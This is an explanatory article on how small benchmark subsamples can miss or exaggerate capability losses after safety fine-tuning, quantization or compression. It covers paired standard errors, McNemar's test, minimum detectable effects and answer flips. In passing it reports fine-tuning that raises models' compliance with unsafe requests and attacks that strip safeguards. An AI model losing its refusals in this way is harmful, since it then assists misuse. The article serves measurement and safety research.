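# Small capability checks after safety-relevant fine-tuning, and the losses they can miss

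## Capability checks after fine-tuning and the claims that rest on them

A capability check tests a language model's general ability before and after fine-tuning (extra training on a chosen set of examples) to see whether the model has become worse. The test usually consists of exam questions with known answers. Suppose a model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 63 of the same questions afterwards. Its accuracy has dropped by two percentage points ("points" from here on). Some researchers would write that the model kept its abilities, others that it lost a little. A different hundred questions might have shown no drop, or a drop of six points. Much AI safety research relies on pairs of scores like these, often from tests of between 100 and 1,000 questions.

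### How fine-tuning changes a model

A large language model produces text by predicting likely next words from the text so far, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first set these parameters by pretraining the model to predict words in an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse requests for dangerous help. Fine-tuning trains this finished model on examples of the desired output, such as worked arithmetic problems or customer-service replies, adjusting its parameters until its output resembles the examples. LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small add-on. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, note that training less than 1% of the parameters typically brings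 large gains on the chosen task.

Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses unsafe requests, even when nobody intends it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two collections of ordinary instructions with no safety-related questions, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests before and after. The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in every case. It rose far less when the researchers trained one of the models on its own answers to the same instructions, so the new content or format of the examples seems to matter more than the mechanics of training. But when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on harmless tasks, only the smallest became more harmful on average, and one that had started with a high rate of harmful answers improved.

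Developers also fine-tune for refusals on purpose. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with s1.1-32B, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short fixed line of thought and a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers on 1,000 test questions fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on three reasoning tests also fell, from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on a milder dataset, in which long reasoning precedes the refusal, lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but reduced the rate of harmful answers only to 30.8%.

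Such losses occur because a model uses the same parameters for every task. Changing them to make the desired answers more likely on the training examples also changes the model's output on other questions. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability forgetting. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe a model fine-tuned to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals, which replies to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. Across 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models, specialised in mathematics, coding or nutrition, they found that scores for general abilities dropped by 33.2 points on average.

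Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found much milder losses, mostly low to moderate, in almost 30 combinations of model and training that reflect common practice. The difference is probably due in part to what each group measured. Many of Tang and colleagues' tests require a model to follow instructions about format or language, an ability that narrow training easily disturbs, whereas Harmon and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions. On this evidence, researchers cannot tell before fine-tuning a model whether the loss will be trivial or severe, so they have to test for it.

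### Benchmarks, and the part of them that researchers run

A benchmark is a published set of test questions, called items, with an agreed way of scoring. Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks. Its test set has 14,079 four-option items from 57 subjects, with at least 100 items per subject. In one high school mathematics item, the task is to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer is 76. A model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of such items right.

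By the middle of 2024, the strongest models scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 items in 14 disciplines and up to ten options per item. GPT-4o led its predecessor GPT-4-Turbo by one point on MMLU and by nine on MMLU-Pro. The choice of benchmark can therefore determine whether a difference between two models is visible, even when every item is used.

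Running every item takes time and money, especially on MMLU-Pro, where models do best if they write out their reasoning before each answer. Fine-tuning research requires many such runs because each version of a model needs its own check. Fraser and colleagues produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) for a single paper. A full MMLU-Pro run on each would require about 1.8 million answers, compared with 15,000 if each checkpoint were tested on only 100 items. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the research group EleutherAI released 2,464 checkpoints of its Pythia models, and that testing checkpoints on that scale may cost more than the original training.

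Researchers therefore often run a subsample, a smaller set of items from the full benchmark. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which the full benchmarks would have taken roughly 200 days to run, while subsamples took about seven. The project used 280 MMLU-Pro items, 20 chosen at random from each discipline. This was defensible because it compared speed, memory and energy use and needed only a rough idea of accuracy. Safety studies also use subsamples, but for a more delicate purpose. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used 560 MMLU-Pro items to check how tampering had affected a model's abilities.

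*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) showed that 100 carefully selected items are enough to estimate a model's score on all of MMLU, with an average error of about 2%, according to Hugging Face. That is excellent for many uses, but the error is about as large as a drop from 65 to 63.

### Two claims that need a capability check

Some researchers report that an attack removed a model's safeguards but left its other abilities intact. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues as an example. The claim about ability matters a great deal, because a model that has lost its competence along with its refusals may agree to every request but be of no use to a criminal.

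Automatic graders do not reliably distinguish unsafe replies from meaningless ones. In one experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions answered safety questions with single letters, and the grading model marked many of these replies as unsafe. A capability check is supposed to guard against this error. If it misses a large loss of capability, the fine-tuning attack looks more dangerous than it is, and developers may hold back a model or pay for a defence because of a threat that hardly exists.

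Other researchers report adding a safety measure without any loss of ability. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) claims that LoRA can make reasoning models safe "without compromising their reasoning performance". Published results conflict. Jiang and colleagues, who built the milder of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, had reported that training on it raised some reasoning scores. When Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples from it, the model lost accuracy on all three tests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning lowers reasoning accuracy, and proposes a method that preserves more of it.

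*SAVeR²* (2026), from November 2026, offers an exact definition of what is at stake. If $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta_r = \mathcal{J}_r(\theta) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0),$$

and a negative $\Delta_r$ is a "safety tax" of that size. On the hundred items of the opening case the change is −2 points. When a claim of no cost is wrong, users receive a weaker model than its developer believes. The losses can also pile up: five rounds of training that each take away two points take away ten in all, although each check, viewed alone, looks as harmless as 65 against 63. And a developer who discovers the cost late may decide to drop the safeguard.

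A weak test favours both the claim that an attacked model keeps its capabilities and the claim that fine-tuning causes no loss of capability. In most research, a small sample works against the people who run the study, since it tends to hide the effect they hope to find. Here they hope to find no effect, and a test with fewer items has less power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real loss of a given size. The two claims differ in how much loss they can tolerate. An attacked model that is two points weaker is nearly as dangerous as before, so the claim about the attack still holds, but a real loss of two points would make the claim of no loss false.

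### One pair of scores, three questions

The check directly measures performance on these hundred items, and the model got two fewer right than before. Even this score could differ a little on a second run, because models often pick their words partly at random. Fraser and colleagues saw such variation when they put the same safety requests to an unchanged model five times.

Percentage changes are easier to judge as counts of answers. In one comparison in *Safety Tax*, training on the milder dataset lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 55.56% to 54.55%. The hardest part of that test, GPQA Diamond, has 198 items according to *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), and the two percentages match 110 and 108 right answers, a loss of two. Huang and colleagues suggest that this model lost less accuracy because its safety examples came from a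 related DeepSeek model. They may be right, since the other two models lost seven and eight percentage points.

More often the reader cares about the full benchmark, and the hundred items are a sample used to estimate the result on it. A two-point drop on all of MMLU-Pro would mean about 240 more wrong answers, and whether a subsample reveals it depends in part on which items are drawn. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize this relation in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortened benchmarks. The complete run yields a result $\widehat{\theta}_{\text{full}}$, the subsample yields an estimate $\widehat{\theta}_{\text{comp}}$, and a good method keeps the gap between them below a chosen tolerance while using fewer resources. They warn that small random subsets can have high variance, so another draw of the same size could give a noticeably different estimate. Their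 definition applies to a score or a ranking, whereas a capability check measures the change between two versions of one model, which an error in either score can distort.

Most claims about preserved capability are about skill, however, and no number of items from one benchmark can establish them. A score can fall while the skill stays intact. The scoring program for MMLU-Pro searches a model's reply for a phrase of the expected form and picks an option at random if it finds no readable answer. If fine-tuning has changed how a model phrases its conclusions so that the program can't read them, the model will score at chance on those items even if its reasoning is sound. Wang and colleagues also tried 24 styles of prompt and found that the wording alone moved scores by four to five points on MMLU and by about two on MMLU-Pro. Harmon and colleagues describe models trained for programming that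 follow an answer about a US president with code, which makes the answer hard to extract. They caution that a model may still know the answer to an item it newly gets wrong if the test failed to draw that knowledge out.

The opposite error, in which a score holds steady despite a real loss, is at least as easy to make. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most earlier studies of forgetting evaluated only a small fraction of the abilities that matter in actual use. Tang and colleagues' nutrition models replied in the user's language 77.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.9% of the time after it, a drop that an English multiple-choice test would not detect. On a benchmark that combines mathematics with formatting instructions, their mathematics models' rate of correct solutions rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, while their score for following the instructions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. A check that counted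 only correct solutions would have recorded the gain of 24 points and missed the loss. In one case, a model solved a polynomial problem correctly but wrote a capital R in its answer, although the prompt allowed only lowercase letters.

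## How large a loss a given number of questions can detect

Researchers can miss a loss even on a benchmark that covers the damaged ability if they run too few of its questions. They can use textbook statistical formulas to calculate how large a loss could go undetected, and several recent papers apply these formulas to language models.

### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model would answer a share $p$ of all items of a certain kind correctly, and a researcher draws $n$ of them at random. Each item yields a score of 1 or 0. The variance of that score is its average squared distance from the mean. With probability $p$ the score lies $1-p$ above the mean, and with probability $1-p$ it lies $p$ below it, which gives a variance of $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Variances of independent scores add up, so the average of $n$ scores has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. Its square root is the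 standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 65% accuracy and 100 items, the standard error is 4.8 points. About 95% of random samples of that size give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, or 9.3 points on either side, so a different hundred items could easily have produced a score of 60% or 70%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

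Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. He treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions, because readers usually care about the underlying skill. Under this assumption, a score on all 14,079 MMLU items still has a standard error of 0.4 points. A reader who only wants to know the full-benchmark score can multiply the standard error by $\sqrt{1-n/N}$, where $n$ is the number of items tested and $N$ is the number in the full benchmark. For 560 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro items, that factor is 0.98, which reduces the error by only about 2%.

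### The standard error of a change

A capability check compares two scores, and each has its own error. If the original model answers one random set of items and the fine-tuned model another, the two variances add up:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 100 items per version and accuracies near 65%, the standard error of the difference is 6.7 points. A reader who knows only the two accuracies has to use the formula for independent samples, even if both versions answered the same items.

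Using the same items removes much of the error, since an item that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, and its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. For each item, take the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. The result is −1 for a lost answer, +1 for a gained answer and 0 for everything else. Let $d$ be the discordance rate, the share of items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, and let $\delta$ be the net change. The squared difference is 1 on discordant items and 0 on the rest, so its average is $d$, and the variance is $d-\delta^2$. For small changes the second term is negligible:

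$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Suppose the model that dropped from 65 to 63 lost eight answers and gained six. Its discordance rate is 0.14, and the standard error of the change is 3.7 points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 9.3 points to a gain of 5.3, so the result is consistent with both serious damage and a real improvement.

The unpaired formula is equivalent to a discordance rate of $2p(1-p)$, or 0.455 at 65% accuracy, which is how often two versions would disagree if their results on each item were independent. Real models disagree much less often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired variance is close to $p(1-p)$, half the unpaired value, which would mean a discordance rate of about 0.23 here. A lower rate is plausible for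 a fine-tuned model and its parent, because they usually have more in common than two separately built models. The calculations below assume a rate of 0.14, which researchers can replace with a measured rate if they keep the result of every item.

### From the standard error to the minimum detectable effect

A two-sided 5% test starts from the supposition that nothing has changed. It rejects that supposition when the measured change, up or down, exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen 5% of the time if the true change were zero. With 100 items and a discordance rate of 0.14, the threshold is 7.3 points. Yet a true loss of exactly 7.3 points would pass it only half the time, because the measured loss comes out below the true one as often as above it. To reach a power of 80%, the true loss has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, since 80% of a normal curve lies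 above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Adding the two distances gives the minimum detectable effect:

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

(The minimum detectable ability difference, or MDAD, in research on shortened benchmarks is a different quantity and concerns the ranking of two models.)

The table applies the formula to common test sizes. The column for separate items assumes accuracies near 65% and the stated number of items for each version.

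| Items | Minimum detectable effect, same items ($d=0.14$) | Minimum detectable effect, separate items | Chance of detecting a true 2-point loss, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5 points | 18.9 points | 8% |
| 250 | 6.6 points | 12.0 points | 13% |
| 560 | 4.4 points | 8.0 points | 24% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 points | 6.0 points | 39% |
| 14,000 | 0.9 points | 1.6 points | over 99% |

A hundred questions are enough to detect a loss as large as the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost in *Safety Tax*. They are almost no help in detecting a two-point loss, which takes about 2,750 questions, and a one-point loss takes about 11,000. Whether an undetected loss of a given size is tolerable depends on the margin, the largest loss that researchers declare in advance to be too small to matter.

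The minimum detectable effect depends strongly on the assumed discordance rate. At 100 items it is 10.5 points, but it would be 6.3 at a discordance rate of 0.05 and 12.5 at a rate of 0.20. Two refinements make less difference. The 10.5 points would fall to 10.4 if the $\delta^2$ term were kept, or to 9.3 with a one-sided test for losses.

In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) tested whether quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, had damaged four models. They ran 500 items from each of four benchmarks, and the largest of the 16 changes was a drop of 3.2 points. The test was too weak for a loss of that size if the discordance rate was 0.10, where the minimum detectable effect is 4.0 points, but not if it was 0.05, where the minimum is 2.8 points. They could not tell which rate applied because they had not kept the results for individual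 items, which would have taken almost no extra effort.

Miller's formula is more general, because it also covers models that answer each item several times. It gives the number of items needed to detect a difference $\delta$:

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

The two $z$ values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above. Each model has an expected score on each item, the average it would reach over endless attempts, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same item again, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per item. Solving for $\delta$ gives the minimum detectable effect:

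$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

When both models answer each item once and score 0 or 1, the numerator under the root equals $d-\delta^2$, which gives the formula used in the table.

In Miller's first example, an item's score is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so repeated answers add no variation. The scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and he sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9. Detecting a three-point difference then takes 969 items, so he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. His second example has 198 items and models whose answers vary. Sampling ten answers per item instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

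Miller makes a small error in both examples. He sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one third between the two models' scores, but he assumes a correlation of 0.5, which gives 1/12. With 1/12, the first example needs 727 items and the detectable difference in the second ranges from 12.9 points down to 6.8, but his advice still holds. The 12.9 points are well above the 7.4 that a discordance rate of 0.14 would give for 198 items, because his assumptions imply that the two models disagree on 42% of the items. If a fine-tuned model's answers vary that much from one attempt to the next, the table above is too optimistic.

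### Missed losses and exaggerated ones

A false negative is a test that finds no significant change although a real one exists. Its probability is 100% minus the power. If fine-tuning lowers a model's true score by two points, a check with 100 paired items will miss the loss 92% of the time, and a check with 1,000 will miss it 61% of the time. A small check will therefore usually find no significant loss whether or not the model lost two points, so that result is very weak evidence that it didn't.

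Underpowered tests were common in language research before anyone used them on safety fine-tuning. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined published claims of progress on GLUE, a collection of language tests, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. On the smallest GLUE test, with 147 items, the average reported improvement was 1.7 points, while the minimum detectable effect was about 5.3 points.

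Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Card and colleagues describe a test with 500 items, a discordance rate of 0.10 and a true difference of two points, which has a power of about 25%. Only a measured difference of roughly 2.8 points or more is significant, so every significant result overstates the true difference, on average by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration factor falls to 1.1.

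With 100 items and a discordance rate of 0.14, the distortion is much worse. The threshold of 7.3 points is more than three and a half times a true loss of two points, and about one in 13 significant results would wrongly show a gain.

Suppose ten research groups each use 100 questions to test a safety method that lowers a model's true score by two points. A measured loss would have to be at least eight points to be statistically significant, and there is a better than even chance that at least one group would find a loss that large. Most of the others would report that the model kept its abilities. The published results would then seem to conflict, although the true loss was the same in all ten tests. Contradictory findings on the safety tax may have arisen partly in this way, though differences between models and training data could also explain them.

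### Items, answers and training runs

So far the error has come mostly from the choice of items. Randomness in the model's answers adds to it. Miller and Wang both split the variance of a score into these two parts, which Wang calls data noise and prediction noise. More items reduce both. More answers per item reduce only prediction noise, but Wang found that it is usually the larger part when two models answer the same items. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, a typical pair of models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance if researchers treat their scores as separate samples. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers to between 2 and 4. (These are thresholds for significance. The minimum detectable effects are about 40% larger in relative terms.)

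Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero to avoid prediction noise, as researchers often do. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false items, a single answer at normal temperature has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the items and 1/6 from the sampling of answers. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is either always right or always wrong on each item. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from the items, so asking each question repeatedly can no longer reduce it.

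Testing the unchanged model twice shows how much of a measured change could come from random variation in its answers. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which studies whether fine-tuning makes models more self-interested or more willing to grant harmful requests. When he finds no change, he also states how large a change his measurements could have missed. A capability check could include both steps with one extra run of the original model.

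Scores also vary between training runs. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA add-on, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and repeated the training with three seeds. On the same 1,000 items, with no randomness in the answers, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They had earlier built five more training sets to improve their scores, and every difference they had been trying to interpret was smaller than the gap between these seeds. Part of the gap may reflect answer format, because the weakest model omitted the requested final line on 41% of the items, against 10% and 3% for the others.

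Variation between runs can also be small. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), the MMLU scores of two Qwen3 models trained with one method had standard deviations of only 0.35 and 0.31 points over three runs. Fraser and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with five seeds and found much larger variation in safety. In the most extreme case, the same small model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

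More items cannot reduce this variation, because one training run produces one model and every item tests that same model. If the run happened to turn out badly, all 14,000 items will reflect it. Wang makes the point mathematically: averaging over items shrinks random influences that act on each item separately, as the sampling of answers does, but a training seed affects many items together. For a single run with a between-run standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, the variance of the measured change is roughly

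$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{d}{n}$$

and only the second term contains $n$. Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is one point. The minimum detectable effect at 14,000 items is then 2.9 points instead of 0.9. If the standard deviation is really 4.4 points, detecting an average loss of two points would take about 38 fine-tuning runs, however many items each model answers. That estimate is very rough, since the 4.4 comes from only three runs.

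Whether this variation between runs counts as error depends on the claim. A developer who wants to release one particular fine-tuned model can ignore it. But a claim that a fine-tuning method preserves capability also applies to future runs, so one run per method can't support it.

The wording of the prompt also adds error that more questions do not reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides the variance due to wording by the number of wordings tried. On MMLU the effect of wording was small. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the questions. But in the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, where other AI models graded the answers, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the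 corrected ones. In the safety test, the choice of grading model was the largest source of variance. Capability checks with an answer key avoid the grading problem. Using the same prompt before and after fine-tuning also cancels any effect of wording that both versions share, though fine-tuning may itself change how a model responds to a wording.

### Items that belong together

All the formulas above assume that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks contain clusters of related questions, such as several about one passage or the same problem with different numbers. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get every question about it wrong, so five such failures give little more information than one.

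Survey statisticians have a simple rule for the damage. With $m$ items per cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between items in the same cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the rule on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of a score from 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation between variants of the same template was 0.74. At that correlation, the rule predicts that using ten templates makes the standard deviation 2.8 times as large, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. The measured increase was larger, at 3.5 times, because the sample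 with 100 templates included a large share of those available, which reduced its own variation.

Clustering affects other benchmarks less. The programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. Qiu found that tasks from the same project were only weakly related, and that drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Miller found that correcting for clusters multiplied the standard error by 3.05 for the reading test DROP but by only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

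The way researchers draw a subsample can create clusters even when the full benchmark has no obvious ones. In a copy of MMLU sorted by subject, for example, the first 100 questions would all come from one subject. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of questions at random from every subject. In a capability check, the changes in score must be independent across questions. If fine-tuning damages chemistry and leaves history alone, the losses cluster by subject even if the original model was equally good at both. To account for such clusters, Miller gives a version of the paired standard error that sums the products of the changes within each cluster.

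### Small samples and the normal curve

The factors 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve. Using them relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows that curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to check this approximation on small tests. At 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed scores, did no better. For a single accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption about likely accuracies. For paired comparisons and clustered items, they found that only the Bayesian methods produced intervals that contained the true value as often as intended in small samples.

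At 100 items these errors are small next to the lack of power, so the normal formulas are good enough for planning a check. They are less reliable for judging its result, because a paired test depends only on the discordant items. The usual choice is McNemar's test, which compares the number of lost answers $b$ with the number of gained answers $c$. In its approximate form, a change is significant at the 5% level when $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$ exceeds 3.84. If a fine-tuned model loses 11 answers out of 100 and gains three, the statistic is 4.57, which is significant. The exact form uses the probability that 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 11 to three, which is 5.7% and therefore not significant. The same eight-point drop can be significant or not, depending on which version of the test the researchers chose.

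If the two versions agree on every item tested, the paired standard error is zero and the 95% interval for the change contains only zero. But two versions that disagree on 3% of all items would still agree on every item in a random sample of 100 about one time in 20.

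## Answers lost and answers gained behind an unchanged average

Two versions of a model can have nearly the same accuracy and still answer different questions correctly. The model that dropped from 65 right answers to 63 may have lost two and gained none, or it may have lost 37 and gained 35. Only the results for individual items can distinguish these cases.

### The two-by-two table

Every item falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model got it right before fine-tuning and whether it got it right afterwards. If the model lost eight answers and gained six, the hundred items divide like this:

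| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 57 | 8 (lost) | 65 |
| Wrong before | 6 (gained) | 29 | 35 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

With $b$ lost and $c$ gained answers among $n$ items,

$$\text{net change} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad d = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

Gains offset losses in the net change but add to them in the discordance rate. If a paper reports only the accuracies of 65% and 63%, the discordance rate could be anywhere from 2% to 72%.

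### McNemar's test

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the items on which two versions differ help decide whether one is more accurate. In the example, 86 items add the same amount to both scores. If the model's true accuracy has not changed, each of the other 14 is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the number of losses behaves like the number of heads in 14 fair coin tosses. In $b+c$ tosses, heads come up $(b+c)/2$ times on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/2$. The observed $b$ therefore lies $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ standard deviations from the average. Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic, and its threshold of 3.84 is 1.96 squared.

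Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use a one-sided version of the exact test, which counts only results that point towards a loss. The p-value is the probability of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ tosses:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}$$

| Items | Lost | Gained | Net change | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | −2 points | 0.25 |
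| 100 | 8 | 6 | −2 points | 0.40 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | −2 points | 0.44 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | −6 points | 0.09 |
| 500 | 50 | 20 | −6 points | 0.0002 |

A drop from 65 to 63 is not significant evidence of a loss under any of the first three divisions. With ten answers lost and four gained, a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided about one time in 11. The last row has the same six-point net loss and the same discordance rate on five times as many items. It is clear evidence of a loss, because a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided only about once in 4,500 times.

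When losses outnumber gains, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. For the model that lost 11 answers and gained three, the exact two-sided test gave a p-value of 5.7%, just short of significance at the 5% level. The one-sided test gives 2.9%, which is significant. Using the one-sided test is legitimate if the researchers decided beforehand to look only for losses, but choosing the direction after seeing the scores doubles the rate of false alarms.

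### Small losses in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, usually through quantization. Developers who compress a model, like those who fine-tune one, need to know whether it has become worse. The researchers tested 13 compressed versions of four models on 25,282 items from six benchmarks (20,282 for the largest model). They also included four controls that in theory change nothing: running the original Llama-3.1 8B a second time, running it with different software, using one processor instead of eight, and using older hardware.

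The researchers used three tests to combine results from the six benchmarks. The first pools all lost and gained answers. The second takes the benchmark with the most significant loss and corrects for having picked it. The third, Fisher's method, combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. If one p-value below 5% from any of the three tests is enough to count a version as worse, the tests flag eight of the 13 compressed versions and none of the controls.

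One setting stored the 8B model's KV cache, its working memory of the text so far, in 8-bit numbers. The model lost 1,241 answers and gained 1,042, a net loss of 0.8 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.00002. A random subsample of 560 items would contain about 27 of the lost answers and 23 of the gained ones, and the p-value would be about 0.3. The smallest loss the pooled test flagged was 0.3 points, in the 70B model. That finding is less certain because its p-value was 0.025 and the researchers ran three tests on each of many versions.

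Gains on some benchmarks can also hide losses on another. Another compressed version of the 8B model lost 577 answers and gained 549 overall, a difference too small to be evidence of damage. But on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, it lost 17 and gained only four. The pooled test did not detect this loss, though the other two did.

Items on which both versions agree cost money to run and add nothing to McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing items whose result is unlikely to change. They ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and discarded the items it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the items on which two compressed versions differed from the original. The method is riskier for fine-tuning, because it would discard an item testing a fact that the original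 model always recalled but that training then erased.

### Why losses and gains nearly cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had described such changes two years earlier in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They call each lost or gained answer a flip, so their flip rate is the discordance rate. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi models with six methods and compared them with the originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. As they removed more layers from a model, flips rose steadily even while accuracy barely changed.

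Random damage to a model can correct about as many answers as it breaks. This seems odd because any change to a right answer on a four-option item makes it wrong, while only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Small disturbances mostly change answers with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. In one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the originally right MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones.

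Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them, and 53 of its wrong answers change. If a third of these change to the right option, it gains 18. If half do, because the right option was often its second choice, it gains 26 and its accuracy drops by only 0.4 points. A later paper, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), builds on the same idea and relates the number of changed decisions to how many items have a margin near zero.

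Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy holds steady. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten, Llama-2-70B scored 7.4 before compression and between 6.8 and 7.2 after it. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because some smaller models scored higher after compression, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. They describe flips only as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed.

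Kübler and colleagues object to treating a high flip rate, or discordance rate, as a sign of damage. A standard 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B had a discordance rate of 8.7%, close to the 9.0% of the version with the compressed KV cache. But the 8-bit version lost 1,095 correct answers and gained 1,106, so it showed no sign of lower accuracy. Because the discordance rate counts changes in both directions, losses must be compared with gains to see whether the model got worse.

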